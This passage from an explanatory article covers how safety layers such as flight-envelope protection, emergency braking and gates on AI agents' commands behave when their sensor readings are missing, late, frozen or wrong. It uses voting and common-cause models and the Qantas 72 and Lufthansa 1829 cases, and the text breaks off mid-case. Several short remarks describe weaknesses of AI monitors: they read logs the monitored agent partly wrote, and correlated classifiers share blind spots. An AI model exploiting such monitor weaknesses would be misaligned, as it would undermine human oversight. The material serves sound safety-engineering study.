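# What a safety layer should do when its own sensing becomes unreliable

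## What is a safety layer, and how can its sensing fail?

A safety layer is a part of a system, separate from the main controller, that is meant to detect or prevent dangerous behaviour. One example is flight-envelope protection in an airliner, which limits pilot commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft. Another is automatic emergency braking in a car. Companies that let AI agents (language models that act through software tools) work on real computer systems often add a safety layer too, by putting a classifier or a gate in front of the agents' actions. All of these depend on readings, which can be missing, late or wrong.

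*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the safety layer worked as intended. A student pilot turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona passed out, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft, but the student heard neither. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

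Four roles are worth keeping apart:

| | Airliner | Car | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main controller | Pilot or autopilot | Driver or driving software | Language model choosing the next action |
| Safety layer | Flight-envelope protection | Automatic emergency braking | Gate that checks each command before it runs |
| Fallback | Simpler control mode with fewer limits | Driver, or a controlled stop | Refusal, or a person who reviews the action |
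| Operator | Flight crew | Driver or remote supervisor | Team that deploys the agent |

The fallback is whatever takes over when a function is no longer available, and the operator is the person or team responsible for the system while it runs. One person can hold several roles. A driver is often the main controller, the operator and the fallback, so withdrawing a function from the car gives the driver more to do.

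The standard engineering version of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a high-performance controller that runs the vehicle and a verified baseline controller that takes over when something threatens the safety conditions. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies the idea to cloud computing, where an AI agent proposes a change to the infrastructure and a gate decides whether the change may run.

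### Monitors and envelope enforcers

Safety layers differ in how much authority they have. A monitor reports its verdict or requests a stop, but does not control the system itself. An envelope enforcer changes or blocks commands to keep the system within set limits. The F-16 had both a monitor (the voice) and an enforcer (the automatic pull-up), and the voice was useless while the pilot was unconscious. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that detection cannot prevent harm unless something can intervene in time. A monitor therefore has to send its verdict to something that can act on it. The possible responses listed in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) are to continue execution, stop it, or hand it to a replanner, a fallback or a human.

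Enforcers have several names. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses "shield" for a layer that rejects or replaces an unsafe command, "safety filter" for one that alters the command as little as possible, and "runtime assurance" for one that switches to a trusted backup. Others use the names more loosely. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, count both filtering and switching as runtime assurance.

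Hobbs and colleagues write an enforcer as a function with two inputs, the command that the main controller wants, $u_{\text{des}}$, and the state of the system, $x$ (position, speed and so on):

$$u_{\text{act}} = f(x, u_{\text{des}})$$

The output $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that goes through, and it stays as close to $u_{\text{des}}$ as safety allows. The safety guarantee holds for any main controller, so nobody has to verify a neural network or a human pilot. But the enforcer also takes $x$ as an input, and in practice it only has an estimate of $x$, so the guarantee depends on the sensors. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) points out that existing safety filters typically assume perfect knowledge of the state, or an estimate that is always accurate enough.

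The same condition applies to AI assistants. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes a filter that replaces an assistant's reply with a safer one when a monitor predicts trouble. The paper's central theorem holds for any fallback policy, as long as the monitor accurately predicts whether that fallback will keep things safe, which is a demanding requirement.

Sensor errors also matter before danger is obvious, because an enforcer has to act on a forecast. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A useful enforcer would have braked much earlier, while nothing looked wrong, based on the measured distance and speed.

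### What the layer reads, and how the readings go bad

In an airliner, sensing mostly means air data. Probes measure air pressure, from which computers work out airspeed and altitude, and vanes measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In a car, sensing means cameras, radar and sometimes LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. An AI monitor reads text: the agent's messages, system logs, and tool calls (the structured requests through which an agent runs a command or edits a file). Unlike a plane's or car's sensors, the monitor reads a record that other software wrote, and sometimes the agent it monitors wrote part of it.

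The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 has useful vocabulary here, which Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, such as a cracked lens. An error is a discrepancy between the measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour, for instance a car that no longer brakes for pedestrians. (Strictly, fog is not a fault of the camera. Possenti and colleagues count it as one anyway, since it corrupts the output just the same.)

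Most sensing problems take one of these forms:

- No reading. The sensor shuts down, or the log service doesn't answer.
- A late reading. The value was right when the sensor took it, and the world has since moved on. An AI monitor that sees a tool call only after the command has run has this problem in an extreme form.
- Noise. Readings scatter around the true value. The nearest thing in an AI monitor is a model that gives different verdicts on the same transcript.
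- Drift. The reading slides slowly away from the truth. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which models drift as a constant offset, takes its magnitudes from the aerospace literature, where they run from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value.
- A frozen value. The sensor repeats one number. *Tureis* (2026), a work on smart-home sensors, notes that the stuck value can lie inside the expected range, so it may look perfectly ordinary.
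- Several sensors agreeing on a wrong value. When one cause disables or misleads several supposedly independent sensors at once, engineers speak of a common-cause failure.

Common-cause failure is the worst of these, since agreement between sensors is normally the reason for believing them. Ice can block several air probes in the same minute, as on Air France 447 in 2009. Fog reduces a camera's contrast and a LiDAR's range at the same time. Fog affects radar much less, but Possenti and colleagues note that reflective surroundings can cause radar to detect "ghost" targets, so mixing sensor types reduces the problem without removing it. For AI monitors, the equivalent would be two classifiers that read the same truncated log or share an underlying model and its blind spots.

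Lateness sounds like the mildest item on the list, so some arithmetic is useful. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, works through a warehouse robot that must be able to stop within the clear floor ahead of it. The distance it needs is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

where $v$ is speed, $\tau$ the delay between sensing and braking, $a$ the braking deceleration and $d_{\text{margin}}$ a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the answer is 0.95 m. Now suppose the delay has crept up to 0.5 s and the safety layer doesn't know. With 1.0 m of clear floor the check still passes, but the robot travels 1.05 m before it stops, and it hits the obstacle. Every distance reading in this story was accurate when the sensor took it.

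### Detected loss and undetected error

A safety layer that detects the loss of a reading is in a very different position from one that treats a wrong reading as good. *Tureis* separates "fail-stop" faults, which shut the sensor down, from faults that only produce incorrect data. Once a system acts on a wrong reading it has accepted as good, Or calls the situation a silent failure. In his warehouse example, a stale map does not show a pallet. A text guardrail passes the instruction "move to the target pallet" because it contains nothing malicious. The low-level controller may also accept the speed command because it treats the map as valid. Every component keeps running, and the robot moves through the aisle using the stale map.

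Both situations occur on a large scale in satellite navigation. Jamming overpowers the satellite signal, so the aircraft loses its position fix, while spoofing transmits counterfeit signals that give it a false one. According to CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide for air traffic control providers, avionics generally detect jamming and often alert the crew. Current avionics do not automatically detect spoofing or give crews a specific alert, and the aircraft may begin to drift or turn off course.

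Detected losses and undetected errors call for different responses. After a detected loss, the system can switch to another source, drop the functions that needed the missing one, and tell the crew. An undetected error triggers none of these steps, so any protection has to be in place beforehand, either as cross-checks or as limits with enough slack to absorb some error. If someone later notices the error, they need to find out which systems have already received the bad value. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which drew on 950 participants from across aviation, found GPS data feeding at least 16 essential aircraft systems. Deselecting GPS in the flight management computer neither turns off the receiver nor protects the ground-proximity warning system, though many crews believed it did both. According to the report, a receiver can also look normal after spoofing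 and still hold false data, so a normal-looking reading is weak evidence that the problem is over.

### Fail open, fail closed, fail-operational

Designers have to choose in advance what happens when the safety layer cannot determine whether an action is safe. A layer that fails open lets the action go ahead unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks it. A fail-operational layer keeps performing its safety function after a fault, at least for a limited time, usually because it has a spare source of readings.

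Failing closed is often the cautious choice for an AI agent's proposed infrastructure change, since the change can usually wait. It makes less sense for a machine already in motion. Gao and colleagues note that freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall, and that cutting power to a machine may release its load. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, and Hobbs and colleagues mention circling as its safe holding pattern. Such systems need a fallback manoeuvre that has been designed and tested, and the manoeuvre itself needs sensor readings. Fail-operational designs can supply these only if the spare is independent. Gao and colleagues warn that a shared fault in power, memory, scheduling or state estimation can disable the main controller and its safeguards together.

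The word "fail-safe" is best avoided because people use it in opposite senses. A fail-safe railway signal shows red when it breaks, so trains stop. A fail-safe electric door lock releases when it loses power, so people can get out. At least one software library uses "fail-safe" to mean carrying on when a check fails. Each usage makes sense in its own context, but a reader who sees only "fail-safe" in a specification can't tell whether an action goes ahead after a failure.

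### False interventions and missed hazards

A safety layer can go wrong in two ways. It can act when there is no danger, which is a false intervention, or fail to act when there is one, which is a missed hazard. Even with healthy sensors, Gao and colleagues describe a usual trade-off in which lowering the alarm threshold causes more false alarms and raising it causes more missed failures. Bad readings are worse than a badly set threshold because they can raise both error rates at once, and then no threshold setting can recover the information the sensor lost.

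Keeping a safety layer running on bad data risks false interventions. CANSO describes an aircraft whose ground-proximity system gave an alert amid satellite interference in April 2024. The aircraft was turning towards the runway at 1,800 feet in clear weather, with clearance to land. The crew climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published altitude for an abandoned approach was 2,000 feet. Luckily, no other aircraft was above them. A false terrain alert can also suppress genuine warnings of other aircraft, so a false intervention by one layer can cause another to miss a hazard.

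One air traffic region next to a conflict zone logged 2,653 interference reports in 2024, including 32 ground-proximity activations and nine uncoordinated climbs. One of the climbs brought two aircraft closer together than the rules allow. CANSO thinks the true numbers are probably higher, because reporting is patchy.

Terrain warning is formally a monitor, but the crew's procedures give it close to an enforcer's authority. An FAA (US aviation regulator) briefing slide describes the pilot's choice as ignoring the alerts or carrying out mandatory evasive manoeuvres. Crews cannot mute the spoken warnings or turn them down. CANSO worries that after enough false alerts pilots will disregard a real one, which would leave them unprotected even with the equipment switched on.

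Openly withdrawing the function risks missed hazards instead. In the OPSGROUP report, the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises crews to inhibit the terrain system's look-ahead mode at cruise altitude if they have an approved procedure for it. The workgroup also names degraded ground-proximity warning as its greatest safety concern, and fears it could undo decades of progress in preventing crews from flying intact aircraft into the ground. These positions are compatible because there is rarely terrain to hit at cruise altitude, so losing the protection there adds little risk, whereas losing it on an approach in cloud among mountains could be catastrophic. Whether to withdraw the function therefore depends on which hazards the layer would protect against in the next few minutes.

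Withdrawal also creates work for someone, often at short notice. In 513 of those 2,653 reports, controllers had to steer the aircraft by radar because it could not navigate on its own. A driver who has been half-watching the road, or an engineer woken to approve an AI agent's queued commands, is in a worse position to take over than a controller at a radar screen, and the F-16 student could not have taken over at all.

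Designers must therefore decide three things before the sensor readings become unreliable. The first is which functions the safety layer should stop, keep or tighten, and what takes over. The second is what it should report to the operator, and when. The third is what record to keep, so that anyone who comes to the system later can see which protections still work.

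## How can a safety layer tell that its readings are wrong?

A safety layer can check a reading against a reference such as a fixed limit, a second sensor or a prediction from physics. It needs a reference because it cannot measure the true speed, distance or angle except through its sensors. The choice of reference determines which faults the check can catch.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
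| Limits on value, rate of change and age | Missing or late readings, wild values, sudden jumps | Slow drift, most frozen values, errors that look normal |
| Comparison of redundant sensors | One sensor that has drifted, jumped or frozen, once the gap is large enough | Sensors that are wrong together, a frozen sensor while nothing is changing |
| Comparison with a physical model | Many shared errors, frozen values once the system moves | Errors smaller than the model's own, errors in readings that the model also uses |

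Many of the best-documented examples come from airliners. Their low-speed protections depend on the angle of attack, the wing angle that the vanes measure.

### Checks on a single sensor

The simplest checks need little beyond the sensor's own output. In *Combining sensor monitoring and fault tolerant control to maintain flight control system*, Ossmann and Joos describe a monitor for angle-of-attack and airspeed sensors that first applies limits to the value and its rate of change. For example, a vane reading of 60 degrees is far outside normal airline flying, and a jump of 20 degrees between two samples is faster than the aircraft can move. The monitor also looks for unwanted oscillations and checks whether the measurement changes when the relevant inputs change, which helps detect frozen values.

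Late readings need a check on age. If each reading carries the time at which the sensor took it, the safety layer can reject anything too old for its stopping calculation. If the warehouse robot's delay creeps up unnoticed from 0.25 s to 0.5 s, this check can expose the problem before the robot hits anything. (It only works if the clocks agree, and if the delay comes after the time stamp.)

None of these checks reliably detects slow drift. A vane whose reading drifts from a correct 3 degrees to an incorrect 6 degrees over ten minutes never shows an unusual angle or rate of change. Built-in tests, which feed a component a known input and check its response, don't help much either, because they mostly test the electronics and the problem may be ice on the vane. Teams that run AI classifiers can similarly test them with known inputs.

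### Comparing sensors and voting

If two sensors differ by a large amount, at least one is wrong, but the safety layer can't tell which. A third sensor can usually resolve the disagreement. For a yes-or-no signal such as "obstacle ahead", the safety layer uses the answer that at least two of the three sensors give. For a measurement, it can use the median, the middle of the three values. If only one sensor is wrong, the median stays within the range of the two good readings, however far off the bad one is.

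Suppose three vanes read 3.0, 3.2 and 12.0 degrees. The median is 3.2. A common industrial scheme instead gives half the weight to the median and a quarter to each of the other readings, which here produces

$$0.5 \times 3.2 + 0.25 \times (3.0 + 12.0) = 5.35 \text{ degrees.}$$

So the bad vane still raises the result by about 2 degrees until the monitor removes it. The monitor removes it once its reading has differed from the combined value by more than a threshold for a set time.

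The threshold has to leave room for normal differences between healthy sensors. *Measuring the Angle of Attack* (Raab and Fezans, 2024) analysed a sharp pitching manoeuvre flown by the German Aerospace Center's research A320. The rotation alone made the local angle of attack differ by about 1 degree between the nose and the middle of the aircraft. A threshold set too low will reject good sensors in manoeuvres like this, but any error below the threshold will pass the check.

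Voting can also miss sensors that freeze in steady flight. In cruise, three vanes might all read 3 degrees for hours. If one freezes at 3 degrees, its reading still matches the others, so voting can't detect the fault. If two freeze, they outvote the one correct vane as soon as the aircraft pitches up, as happened on Lufthansa 1829 in 2014. Raab and Fezans warn that a frozen vane can effectively disable the envelope protection without anyone noticing.

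### How much voting helps

Suppose each of three sensors is wrong with probability $p = 0.001$ when the safety layer needs it, and that the errors are independent. Two-out-of-three voting can fail if exactly two sensors are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

That is about 3 in a million, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a single sensor. The figure is slightly too high for measurements, because two independent errors may point in opposite directions and leave the correct reading in the middle, or the three values may be so scattered that the layer detects the lack of a majority.

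The weak assumption is independence. The usual way to relax it is the beta-factor model, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, sets out in lecture slides on risk assessment. The model splits a component's failure rate $\lambda$ into an independent part $\lambda_I$ and a part $\lambda_C$ that comes from causes shared with the other components:

$$\lambda = \lambda_I + \lambda_C, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda_C}{\lambda}$$

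So $\beta$ is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. In the model a shared cause always takes out every component at once. Applied to the three sensors, this gives approximately

$$P \approx \beta p + 3\left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the first term is $10^{-4}$ and the second is about $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$. The vote now fails about 1 time in 10,000, which is roughly 34 times the rate calculated by assuming independent failures.

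Nearly all of that comes from $\beta p$, the term without a square. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same type leaves this term unchanged in this model. Making every sensor ten times more reliable reduces it by a factor of ten, while the independent term shrinks by a factor of a hundred. Three voting sensors can be at most $1/\beta$ times as reliable as one, which is ten times here. Sensors that fail from the same cause may also well agree with each other, and then the voter cannot detect the fault.

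According to Rausand, $\beta$ for sensors comes out between 1% and 10% when estimated with the checklist in the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, which has about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation and maintenance. Even at 1%, common causes would account for about three quarters of the failures in the voting example.

Field data suggest the standard's range may be too low, at least in one industry. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest a $\beta$ of 15% for process transmitters and for gas and fire detectors, compared with 6% or 7% in the industry's data handbook. They conclude that earlier reliability predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. The rates varied a lot between installations, and some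 had no common-cause failures for certain equipment. The 15% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for aircraft probes, though 10% doesn't look exaggerated.

The model is crude in two ways. It assumes that a shared cause disables either one sensor or all of them, so it cannot represent the Lufthansa 1829 case, in which two of three vanes froze. It also treats shared failures as simultaneous. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a room that has become too humid, which are all more likely to fail but may do so a long time apart. An operator who finds the first failed detector and investigates the cause may still have time to prevent the others from failing.

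### Finding the shared cause

Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. In practice, analysts look for coupling factors by checking whether the items share a design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. Two pressure sensors connected to the same tap both fail when solids plug it, and two sensors on separate taps can still fail together if one technician miscalibrates both.

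*An Analytical Redundancy Framework for Detecting Common-Cause Failures in Aircraft Air Data* (Porcescu, 2026) lists icing, volcanic ash, bird strikes, nesting insects, blocked drains, manufacturing defects and maintenance errors as causes of such failures. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, points to several recent events which showed that one cause can corrupt two or more air data readings consistently, get past the existing cross-checks and feed wrong values to the flight controls.

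### Comparison with a physical model

If every vane can be wrong at once, the safety layer needs a comparison that doesn't depend on vanes. Airliners already carry a good candidate. The inertial reference system measures rotation and acceleration from inside the fuselage, away from ice and insects. From its data, a computer can predict what the angle of attack ought to be. The difference between the measured and predicted values is called a residual:

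$$R = \alpha_{\text{measured}} - \alpha_{\text{predicted}}$$

The residual should stay near zero when the sensors are working properly and grow when one is not, but in practice it also grows when the prediction is poor. Raab and Fezans tested three kinds of residual on recordings from the A320. All the sensors were working, so every departure from zero was a potential false alarm.

| Prediction | Turn in a 42-knot wind | Slowing towards a stall | Sharp pitching |
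| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angle from inertial velocity | About 2° off | Near zero | Up to about 1° off |
| Angle from a lift model | Near zero | Almost 2° off | Mostly 0.3° off, one peak of 1.2° |
| Rate of change of the angle | Within 0.15°/s | Within 0.3°/s | Up to about 1°/s off |

Each prediction has its own weakness. Inertial velocity describes motion relative to the ground, but the wing responds to motion relative to the air, so wind makes the two differ. The difference changes when the aircraft turns, even if the wind is constant.

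The lift model estimates the wing's angle of attack from the measured forces. It assumes that lift rises in a straight line with angle, which stops being true near a stall, so the check is least accurate when the protection is most needed. The model also needs air pressure measurements, so a blocked pressure probe can corrupt both its estimate and the airspeed reading.

The rate comparison looks best in the table, and Raab and Fezans think it may be useful, but they had no faulty sensors to test it on. It should be good at detecting a vane that freezes while the aircraft is pitching, but poor at detecting a constant offset, which has no rate of change. A drift of 0.1 degrees per second would also stay inside the normal scatter, though it would add up to 6 degrees in a minute.

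Ossmann and Joos combine residuals with the single-sensor checks and run the combination separately for each of the six sensors (three for angle of attack and three for airspeed). Standard monitoring can handle only one faulty sensor in a group of three. Because their design doesn't check a sensor against the others in its group, it can keep using the last good sensor after two have failed. It raised no false alarms in about 3,000 simulated flights without faults, including gusts and wind shear, and detected every fault when faults were added to the same flights.

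These are strong results, but zero failures in 3,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of around 1 in 1,000, which is far too high for a function that airlines would use on millions of flights. The simulations also included only faults that engineers had thought of.

Research on simultaneous faults is newer. Porcescu runs three independent estimators in parallel, one each for the captain's, first officer's and standby sensors, and takes the median of their outputs. In an Airbus simulation environment, this method recovered the true airspeed and angle of attack even when every physical sensor was faulty, each in a different way.

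Avoiding false alarms may be the harder requirement. *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems* (Goupil, 2026) describes the fault-free tests that Airbus wants new monitors to pass in a project for EASA. The tests include stalls, sideslip, sudden 30-knot headwinds and four wind profiles reconstructed from real flights. Another test is a very long, uneventful cruise, to check that the algorithm doesn't slowly diverge.

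### How long to wait

A reading that briefly crosses a threshold may be noise, so most monitors declare a fault only if the disagreement persists.

Even a short wait before reacting makes false alarms much rarer. Suppose, using made-up but plausible numbers, that a monitor takes 25 samples a second and noise pushes 1% of them over the threshold. If the monitor reacts to a single bad sample, it will raise a false alarm about every 4 seconds. If it requires three in a row, the chance for any given run of three is one in a million, and false alarms come about every 11 hours. If it requires five in a row, they come about once in 12 years of continuous running, and the wait is still only 0.2 seconds.

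This assumes that successive samples are independent, but during real disturbances they often aren't. The gusts in Goupil's tests last 5 or 10 seconds. If a gust causes a false residual, a 0.2-second timer is too short to filter it out, and a timer long enough to outlast the gust would leave a real fault in the system for just as long.

The wait also has to fit into the time available:

$$t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{response}} < t_{\text{hazard}}$$

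Here $t_{\text{switch}}$ is the time to change to another source or fallback, $t_{\text{response}}$ the time that the safe manoeuvre takes, and $t_{\text{hazard}}$ the time until harm becomes unavoidable without it. In the simulations by Ossmann and Joos, detection took 0.87 seconds on average but 11.04 seconds in the slowest case. An 11-second delay would probably be acceptable when the research A320 slowed gently towards a stall, because the angle of attack took over a minute to climb from 9 to 17.5 degrees. But in the sharp pitching manoeuvre, the nose moved at almost 10 degrees per second, and at that rate the same margin could disappear in about a second.

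Simple timers also handle intermittent faults badly, because each brief return to normal resets the timer. A counter that rises with each bad sample and falls slowly with each good one handles them better. Another option is to ignore a suspect reading immediately and hold the last good value while the timer runs. That works for isolated spikes, but a new spike that arrives as the hold expires can be accepted as valid, as happened on Qantas Flight 72 in 2008.

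### When the sensor is a neural network

In a car or robot, the "reading" is often the output of a neural network that finds people and vehicles in camera images. Range and rate checks help much less here, because an image of a street is valid with or without a pedestrian in it.

Detection networks attach a confidence score to each object they report, but a safety layer that relies only on low scores as a warning can miss some errors. *TRIM* (2026) points out that a missed object may leave no candidate detection at all, and so no score to check.

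When a system does report a confidence score, the score can be high even though the reading is wrong. A typical classifier computes a number for each category and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. If "road" gets 8 and "person" gets 2, the standard conversion gives "road" a probability of 99.75%. This probability depends only on the gap between the two numbers. The network learned to produce that gap from its training images, and the formula doesn't measure how different a new image is from those. The network can therefore give a strange object a much higher number for "road" than for "person", which results in a score near 100%.

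A confidence score can be used as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of detections with a confidence of 90% are correct. Engineers can measure and adjust calibration only for the kinds of images they test on, so good calibration in daylight doesn't imply good calibration in sleet. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about planners that treat another driver's intention as settled once its probability passes a threshold such as 0.95. Any safety response that follows is only as good as the calibration of the system that produced the probability.

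Out-of-distribution detection checks the input instead of the score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes it as monitoring whether new inputs are sufficiently similar to the model's training data. One method stores the network's internal features for its training images and measures how far a new image lies from its nearest neighbours. This helps detect when a car has left the conditions its designers planned for. But because it detects unfamiliarity rather than danger, it may flag an odd but harmless billboard and raise no alarm when the network misses a half-hidden pedestrian on an ordinary street.

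In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 people. They labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person, then tested how well various monitors could tell safe images from unsafe ones. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a monitor ranks a random unsafe image as riskier than a random safe one, so guessing scores 50%. Three standard out-of-distribution methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%.

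They were nearly useless for this purpose. The photographs were broadly similar to the training data, so there was little novelty to find, but the detector still missed over a third of the people.

The new monitor in the paper scored 92.9%. The researchers trained it on examples where they knew whether the detector had missed someone. It compares the detector's internal features with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats a mismatch as a sign of failure. When the monitor rejected suspicious images, with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the share of people found in the remaining images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. (So the detector still missed about 15% of the people in images that the monitor had accepted.)

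The labels and the detector's internal features seem to account for most of the performance. A simpler monitor with the same labels but only DINO's features reached 69.1%, while one that used both DINO's and the detector's features, without the special mismatch measure, reached 83.7%.

The monitor's AUROC dropped to 80.3% across six unfamiliar image sets, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather. With the threshold unchanged, the share of people found in accepted images rose from 29.1% to only 34.2% on average across the six. In bad weather, the relevant set for a car, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the monitor removed only about one miss in six. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new domains as well, but its own results don't support that.

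A 5% false-alarm rate would also be high for driving. At ten safe images a second, it would mean a false alarm every two seconds if the errors were independent. A vehicle could require several alarms in a row, but that brings back the timer problem. The monitor must also run a second large network on every image it checks, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the resulting delay to future work.

All these figures apply to particular image sets. Zheng and colleagues find the same limitation across research on automated vehicles, where designers often have formal guarantees for physical hazards but rely heavily on testing for unfamiliar inputs.

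### Sharing a camera with the main controller

In the monitor built by Zimmermann and colleagues, two networks process the same image. The monitor should raise an alarm if the image becomes unrecognisable, because the networks' descriptions would then probably diverge. A camera that keeps delivering the same clear picture from five seconds ago is harder to detect, because both networks would process an image of a normal street and might agree about it completely.

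The same reasoning applies to any safety layer that gets its information about the world from the system it checks. Suppose the driving software misses an obstacle 1 time in 1,000, and so does the automatic braking. If the misses are independent, both fail together 1 time in a million. If 10% of the misses have a shared cause, both fail together about 1 time in 10,000. If both rely on the same camera, the braking system may add no protection against faults in that camera. A shared state estimate (the software's combined best guess of position, speed and surroundings) is at least as bad, because one error in it affects every function that uses it. *Towards Safe World Models* extends this to learned components, where shared training data or internal representations can make a model and its evaluator fail together.

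Running different software on the same sensor helps with some of this. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle monitor that compares the outputs of different perception models and flags inconsistencies, and a second monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes. Its first evaluation was qualitative and did not test the automatic switch to a fallback. Even if the comparison works well, two models that read the same blinded camera lack the same information. Some carmakers, including Tesla, also use software to detect when a camera's view has degraded.

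Independent sensors provide a stronger check, but they are expensive. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on ADDSAFE, a European project on aircraft fault diagnosis, notes that redundant hardware adds weight and complexity, which raises manufacturing and maintenance costs. In cars, according to *TRIM*, extra sensors purely for monitoring are not always cost-effective. Extra sensors also produce more conflicting readings, and someone has to decide how the vehicle should respond to each conflict.

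A safety layer needs an independent measurement of the quantity its decision depends on, but not necessarily a second copy of everything. A warehouse robot could carry a simple distance sensor wired directly to the brakes, with no connection to the map or the main camera. The sensor couldn't distinguish a pallet from a person, but it could stop the robot from hitting either, including the pallet missing from Or's stale map.

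## What happens when a safety layer acts on wrong readings?

Angle-of-attack protection lowers an aircraft's nose because pilots do the same to escape a stall. If the angle reading is false and the aircraft is flying normally, the same command can throw people out of their seats or fly the aircraft into the ground. In the cases below, the false angle came from a brief data spike, from two frozen vanes and from a sensor that gave wrong readings. An A320 also pitched down in 2025, but the fault seems to have started in a flight-control computer.

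### Qantas 72, October 2008

An Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet towards Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces many of them to the unit's processor, which attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The false angle-of-attack values came in spikes of less than a second, and the unit marked them as valid.

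The flight-control computers compared the three angles 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the median for more than a second, they rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight, but these spikes were too short to trigger a rejection. For short errors, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then took one fresh sample without comparing the sensors or limiting how far the value could jump.

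A first spike started the hold, and a second happened to be present 1.2 seconds later. In simulations, Airbus reproduced the aircraft's movement with a false 50.6 degrees from unit 1 and a true 2.3 degrees from unit 2. The computers averaged the two:

$$\frac{50.6 + 2.3}{2} \approx 26 \text{ degrees}$$

The averaging made things worse. The system dropped this protection whenever its working value went above 30 degrees, so it would not have acted on 50.6 degrees alone, but it could still act on the average of 26 degrees.

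A median would have given about 2.3 degrees. Airbus had good reason not to use one, because vanes 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. In a sideslip they can both be wrong in the same direction, which would make the median wrong even if vane 1 were right. Airbus had already rewritten the algorithm it used instead, after flight tests exposed a problem with an earlier version.

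The computers commanded 10 degrees of nose-down elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the aircraft). High-angle-of-attack protection supplied 4 degrees, and a function that counters pitching up at high speed supplied 6. The captain pulled back immediately, but for about 1.8 seconds his sidestick had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it returned to its cruising altitude. The pitch-down threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew, 12 of them seriously.

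Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again, and this time the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. During the first pitch-down, the computer in charge had detected a mismatch between its two internal channels, and another computer had taken over. But the new one ran the same filter on the same data. Separate teams had programmed the two channels in each computer to avoid shared coding errors, but both teams worked from the same specification.

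The crew could have prevented all this by switching off the air data half of unit 1 in the two minutes before the first pitch-down, but they received no message to do so. They had stall and overspeed warnings, a disconnected autopilot, and a fault message for the other half of the unit, which measures motion. The ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected them to find the right switch.

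Eight days later, Airbus told A330 crews to switch off both halves of the unit after such a fault. That December, the same fault appeared on another of the airline's A330s. The crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that switching it off prevented a pitch-down, because in 2006 a crew had left the same fault running for 30 minutes without any effect on the flight controls. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold from the software and added a check that rejects an oscillating sensor for the rest of the flight.

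### Lufthansa 1829, November 2014

The interim report by Germany's accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015), describes an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao with 109 people on board. As it climbed through about 19,500 feet, at an outside temperature of -35°C, two of its three vanes froze. The flight recorder shows them stuck at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, which are both ordinary values.

The frozen vanes became dangerous because the limit fell. The A321's protection acts above an angle that Airbus calls AlphaProt, which decreases as the aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound. About seven minutes after the vanes froze, AlphaProt had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the measured angle of 4.5 degrees that the computers were using.

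While the autopilot is on, the protection activates only when the angle is one degree above AlphaProt. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the airspeed scale and disconnected the autopilot, as most pilots probably would. This removed the one-degree margin, and the protection activated immediately.

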